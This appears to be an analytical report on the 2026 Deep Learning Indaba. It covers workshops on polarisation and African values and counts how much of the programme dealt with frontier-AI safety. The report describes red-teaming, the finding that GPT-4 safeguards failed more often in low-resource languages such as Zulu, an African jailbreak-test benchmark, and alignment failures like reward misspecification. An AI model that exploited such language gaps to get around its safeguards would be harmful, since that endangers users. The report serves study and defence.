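Adem Chanie Ali, Seid Muhie Yimam and Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad ran a one-hour workshop about online polarisation on 6 August 2026. In their description, they argued that disinformation and hate speech on social media can worsen violence, displacement and gender-based harm in conflict-prone regions. Their main example was the 2020–2022 war in northern Ethiopia, which the federal government and its allies fought against forces from the Tigray region.

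Ali, Yimam and colleagues had already studied this war in *Silenced voices* (2025), using in-depth interviews, focus groups and documents to examine how social media affected the conflict and women's part in peacebuilding. In *Digital Warfare Transforming Political Rhetoric* (2026), Abbink analysed aggressive memes that people repeated online and argued that the memes helped to perpetuate the conflict and made it harder to establish facts. Studies like these can show how propaganda worked and how people experienced it, but not how much of the violence would have happened without it.

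The workshop also presented results from POLAR, a dataset covering 22 languages. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *POLAR* as a benchmark for detecting polarisation across languages, cultures and events. All three workshop organisers co-wrote the paper. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) turned the same problem into a shared task, in which research teams compete to build the best system.

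The organisers hoped that such systems could give early warning of violence. This is much harder than scoring well on a benchmark, because dangerous posts are rare. If 1,000 of a million posts incite violence, a system that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones would raise 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be dangerous, and human moderators who know the language would still have to read the flagged posts. Polarised language is also much more common than incitement, and most of it does not lead to violence.

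Someone also has to act on the warnings. DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War*, written amid fears of a new war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, called for pressure on social media companies to curb violent speech. That would make the platforms responsible, and they already have the posts and can remove them. A government that ran the detector could use it against critics, especially if it were a party to the conflict. The workshop promised "ethically designed" methods, but its description did not specify who would operate them.

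### Which African values?

On 7 August 2026, Hellina Nigatu, Abeba Birhane and Teanna Barrett held a workshop called "An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape". They praised the Indaba for helping to build a thriving community but wrote that discussion of which African values should anchor its technical work was "largely missing" from such spaces. They planned to draw on decolonial theories and bring together AI researchers, ethicists and sociologists.

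Decolonial theory starts from the claim that colonial power outlasted colonial rule. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term "coloniality" for the rankings of people, work and knowledge that continue to favour former colonial powers after independence. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o made a related argument that schooling in a coloniser's language teaches children to see the world, and themselves, through the coloniser's culture.

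Applied to AI, the theory raises questions about who supplies data and cheap labour, who profits, who bears the risk of experiments, and whose knowledge counts as universal. Shakir Mohamed, a founder of the Indaba, and two colleagues discussed these questions in the 2020 paper "Decolonial AI". One example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in Western ones. On this view, a fairer model is not enough if outsiders still choose the problem and define success. An English-centred benchmark would be a small example of coloniality because it applies one culture's standard to everyone.

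Two African philosophers have raised serious objections that apply to a search for what is "uniquely African" about a community that spans a continent with more than 2,000 languages. Paulin Hountondji of Benin rejected the idea that Africans share one collective philosophy because he thought it hid their disagreements. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has argued that calls to decolonise everything underrate Africans' agency, because people who adopt an idea of European origin may have good reasons for it and make it their own. In her letter to the community, Chasi wrote that no two African experiences are the same but that Africans still share an understanding of their values.

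Values matter most when they change a decision. For example, if a language belongs to a community, the consent of each speaker may not be enough to license a collection of recordings. The organisers of Wamoja.Africa, another 2026 workshop, proposed cooperatives that would own data and computing power together. They translated the workshop's name from Swahili as "those who are one". Cooperatives exist all over the world, so the idea could express an African value without being unique to Africa.

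The symposium "Responsible AI: from Africa to the World", at the Indaba in Kigali on 22 August 2025, is one test of the complaint that this debate is largely missing. Its abstract, in IJCAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), described the African AI community as "unique" and as leading responsible AI efforts globally. The panel was to discuss how that leadership could grow, how to collaborate internationally, and whether researchers elsewhere could learn from the African approach. The announced speakers included the head of Google Research Africa, managers from Microsoft and IBM, and the editor of *Nature*.

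None of the announced questions was about the values behind the African approach or how it differs from a Western one. The abstract came closest by mentioning community-based research, but it presented this as a strength for others to support and learn from. The speakers may have gone further on the day, but the symposium as announced supports the complaint. IJCAI assumed that a distinctive African approach exists and moved on to partnerships and publishing.

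Other evidence counts against the complaint. The Indaba's code of ethics begins with *ubuntu*. Birhane had also already raised the subject in a letter that the Deep Learning Indaba published in 2024, which urged members to take guidance from pan-African thinkers, including Steve Biko, Thomas Sankara and the Ugandan feminist scholar Sylvia Tamale. "Largely missing" seems fair for sustained debate on the programme, but too strong for the Indaba as a whole.

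In Lagos, the organisers gave this debate on African values three hours. It ran at the same time as the TrustAI workshop, which discussed whether AI judges respect those values, so members had to choose between the two sessions.

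## How much attention do frontier-AI safety questions get?

Frontier-AI safety is work on severe risks from highly capable AI, such as systems that pursue goals nobody intended, loss of human control, and large-scale misuse. Of the 37 main sessions at the 2026 Indaba, one was mainly about such risks and six were mainly about fairness, social harm or values.

### Counting the 2026 sessions

These figures come from sorting the titles and descriptions in the programme that the Deep Learning Indaba published. Each session goes into one category, according to its main subject:

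- **Frontier-AI safety:** severe risks from highly capable AI, or methods for finding and preventing harmful or misaligned behaviour in general-purpose models.
- **Fairness, social harm or values:** bias, harm that AI does to people, or whose values and interests it serves.
- **Other:** everything else. A session about building a tool for a neglected language belongs here, even if the aim is to include more people.

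The count leaves out invited talks, sponsor sessions, mentoring and posters. Two workshops ran over two slots each and count once.

| Format | Frontier-AI safety | Fairness, social harm or values | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 1 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Tutorials | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Skills sessions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Keynotes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Closing panel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 6 | 30 | 37 |

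The safety session is the red-teaming workshop. The six sessions in the next column are TrustAI, the workshops on online polarisation and on African values, "Whose Intelligence?", Blessing Ogbuokiri's tutorial and Margaret Mitchell's keynote. Safety's share is slightly larger when measured by time, at 3 of the 49 workshop hours, or about 6%.

Some of these decisions are debatable. "Whose Intelligence?" included catastrophic risk among its topics, and TrustAI dealt with model judges, which developers also use in safety training. A skills session called "Adversarial Thinking in AI Systems" covered attacks on models as an ordinary security problem. "How Do We Know AI Works?" dealt with the safety of clinical tools. Wamoja.Africa promoted "cooperative AI", which is also the name of a research field on getting AI agents to cooperate. Counting all five as safety would bring the total to six of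 37. A stricter reader could count none, since the red-teaming workshop may have spent most of its time on everyday harms.

The boundary between the other two categories is softer still. Vukosi Marivate's keynote on benchmarks, the closing panel on sovereignty, and the workshops on digital public infrastructure and participatory evaluation all touch on values or exclusion. Moving those four would raise the middle column from six to ten and leave the safety count alone. (The programme also prints the description of an intellectual-property session under the title of a workshop on supply chains. Both count as other.)

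A comparison with earlier years would need a full programme. IBM Research described only three of the 2025 workshops, on business and finance, trustworthy AI, and robotics. None was about frontier-AI safety, but three sessions that IBM chose to join can't show whether attention has grown.

### The red-teaming workshop

Jonathan Shock, Sumaya Nur Adan, Joanna Wiaterek and Annette Hübschle had a three-hour workshop on the programme for the morning of 6 August. They described it as a working introduction to red-teaming that participants could adapt to African languages and uses. They argued that AI systems are spreading across African settings faster than the tools to evaluate their safety.

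In red-teaming, a team first writes down what a system should never do, such as give dangerous medical advice, and who would be harmed if it did. Testers then try to make the system do it, record every attempt, and grade the results against rules they agreed on beforehand. After the developer changes the system, the testers repeat their attempts to see whether the change worked. They should also check that the system hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

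A clean result proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So even after 300 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million requests. The formula also assumes the attempts resemble ordinary use. Skilled testers look for weak spots and find failures sooner, but only in languages they know.

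Language matters because developers do much of their safety training and testing in English. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found that GPT-4's safeguards failed far more often in languages with little training data, including Zulu, than in English. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the current size of the gap is unclear.

The newer *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* comes from a competition on the Zindi platform supported by GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators. In the competition, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. After checking these, the organisers kept 4,216 reproducible tests covering African languages and text that mixes languages. Developers can use the tests to find and fix failures. The number of tests does not show that models are less safe in African languages, because showing that would require running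 matching tests in English.

The workshop's leaders had already been arguing for this kind of work. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, published by Brookings in May 2025, Wiaterek and two colleagues included red-teaming in the safety capacity they wanted African countries to build. Three months later, Shock, Adan and Wiaterek co-authored *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), which proposed an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

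So was Scott Timcke. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), he said that safety is broader than technical fixes such as red-teaming, and called for attention to labour markets and dependence on foreign companies for data. He has a point, since red-teaming a model may not show whose jobs it will replace.

### AI agents and artificial general intelligence

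"Whose Intelligence?", a 90-minute workshop on 7 August, was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its hosts were the African branch of ML Collective, a research community. ML Collective's *Whose intelligence?* sets out four "tensions" in building agents on frontier models:

- **Safety and policy:** whether safeguards designed for Western settings work in African ones, and how to reduce catastrophic risks from agents while taking account of culture.
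- **Infrastructure:** whether developers with little computing power can build agents without becoming more dependent on foreign systems.
- **Cultural alignment:** whose idea of a good answer or a trustworthy source a model has learned.
- **Value extraction:** whether African users are improving products that other people own.

Catastrophic risk appears in one question under the safety heading, which is one of four. If the time had been split equally among the headings, safety would have had less than 23 minutes. The organisers held that relying on frontier models by default is insufficient and sometimes harmful, though they did not oppose using them.

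The organisers' argument about value extraction needs some qualification. They wrote that African developers and users generate data and feedback that flow back to improve the models, but this depends on the contract, and several leading companies have said that they do not train on business customers' data by default. The organisers' related point about skills does not depend on data, because a team that always rents a model gets little practice in building one.

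The organisers planned to end the workshop with a record of positions and disagreements, and promised to publish it as an open preprint. The preprint does not appear to be out yet. It would help show how much of the discussion was about safety.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, came up in a smaller setting, as the subject of one of five mentoring sessions on the morning of 5 August. Participants could sign up for an hour at 7 a.m. with a research program manager whose team studies the world after AGI, including its risks. The mentor, who is not named in the programme, had previously spent three years managing work on Google's Gemini models. The invitation included a question about what participants thought AGI would mean for their communities.

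### A tutorial on alignment that is missing from the programme

The Deep Learning Indaba also accepted a tutorial called "Understanding Model Alignment: Concepts and Practical Steps", by Michael Mollel, Winnie Mangeni and Innocent Charles. Alignment means making an AI system behave as the people responsible for it intend. The tutorial was one of eight on the accepted list, but the programme as it stood on 5 August, after the scheduled tutorial days, contains only the other seven. Neither list includes a reason for the difference, and it is unclear whether the tutorial took place. If it did, the safety count would be two of 38.

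Its abstract covers more of the standard safety curriculum than any session on the programme. It opens with real examples of misaligned behaviour in deployed systems, then introduces two ways training can go wrong.

*Reward misspecification* happens when the reward used in training does not match what the developer wants. For example, a health chatbot trained to get high user ratings may learn to reassure people who should see a doctor. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment.

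*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training, which is a failure of inner alignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

The abstract then turns to preference training, the usual way of making a language model helpful and polite. People compare two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, r, so that

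P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best balance between these aims multiplies the original odds of A over B by

e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

The tutorial was also to cover aligning models to diverse cultural values, and the formula shows why that is hard. Suppose that 80 of 100 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, and that the model starts by giving each answer half the time. The scores then satisfy e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 4. With β = 1, the trained model gives answer A 80% of the time, matching the split among the people. With β = 0.5, the odds of A rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. With β = 0.1, they are more than a million to one. If the 20 people who prefer B share a language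 or religion, the model in this last case almost never gives the answer their community prefers, even though everyone rated honestly and the training worked as designed.

Direct preference optimisation, another method in the abstract, aims for the same balance but learns from the comparisons without a separate scoring model. It is simpler and usually needs less computing power, which suits groups that have little, but it does not help the 20. In constitutional AI, the developer writes down principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. The model replaces many of the human raters, so the poor judgements that researchers found in Igbo could pass into training.

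The tutorial was to end with open problems, including *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot check unaided. For example, a reviewer may miss a flaw in thousands of lines of code. One proposal is to have another model point out flaws, but the reviewer then has to decide how far to trust that model.

Most of the practical work the abstract describes, such as collecting preferences and fine-tuning an open model, would be as useful for reducing biased or rude answers as for reducing severe risks. An African student could learn much of it without access to a frontier laboratory.

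### Which risks should come first?

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, argued in 2025 that Africa should not even be talking about AI while people lack electricity. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) quotes him when discussing why African governments pay little attention to AI safety. One explanation is that safety is a luxury good, which governments seek only after meeting basic needs.

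Iluobe and Selvan saw some merit in this explanation but raised two objections. First, disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and technological dependence is growing. Second, large technology companies influence governments' priorities, so governments do not choose between safety and growth independently.

The first objection is much stronger for some risks than for others. It shows that a government with few resources has reason to act on election disinformation this year, but it gives less reason to spend time on misaligned systems, which Iluobe and Selvan class separately, with the concentration of power, as longer-term "structural" risks.

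Their evidence on governments is fairly clear. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, together with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development high in every strategy. For safety, which they defined broadly enough to include ethics and governance, they rated six of the 13 countries low and only Nigeria and Morocco high. Structural risks got little attention anywhere. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of public documents, and they had to leave some documents out because of language. The study cannot show what African AI researchers think, since governments wrote the documents.

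Others put present harms first because they see them as part of how advanced AI gets built. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Development knowledge politics and imagining the future of AI in Africa* points to Congolese children who mine minerals for digital devices and to Kenyans who moderate content. It argues that pursuing more advanced AI without changing these conditions depends on exploiting Africans. This is a serious objection to racing to build more advanced AI, but not to safety research, since someone who accepts it could also want frontier development to slow down because of severe risks.

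Arguments for paying more attention to severe risks often start with weak institutions. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how catastrophe could follow if people gradually lose meaningful oversight of AI where regulators are weak. It argues that this danger is more acute in Africa. The mechanism is plausible, but the post's examples are surveillance tools and disinformation, which people on the other side of the debate also want to tackle.

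Segun and colleagues go furthest in combining the two sets of concerns. They define safety to include significant threats to people and the environment, from election interference to job losses and loss of control. By that definition, the polarisation workshop and probably all six sessions in the middle column would count as safety, for a total of seven out of 37. Their evidence is strongest on current misuse. They cite OpenAI's report that it banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation. The organisation had used ChatGPT to generate comments during Ghana's presidential election campaign, which shows an attempt to influence voters but not whether it succeeded.

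They also found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Their plan includes the language tests, an African AI safety institute, protection for the people most exposed to economic harm, public education and a yearly forum at the African Union.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what African researchers can change. Disaster planners divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, and how badly it would hurt them. Few people at the Indaba can influence how a company in California trains its next model, so research on that hazard may look like a poor use of scarce time. Researchers there have more influence over exposure and the severity of harm. They can find out which safeguards fail in Hausa before a ministry adopts a model, and help hospitals and banks keep working if an AI system fails. This is a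 good reason to choose evaluation and preparedness over trying to match the frontier companies' alignment teams, and it makes the red-teaming workshop a sensible place to start. Companies still have to act on what testers report, which is one reason to want an institute that they take seriously.

Training of this kind is also growing outside the Indaba. At the University of Cape Town, where Shock works, a new hub plans honours courses in African AI safety and technical AI safety, and a series of red-teaming workshops. Its initial funding also comes from abroad. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists the hub's funders as Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office.
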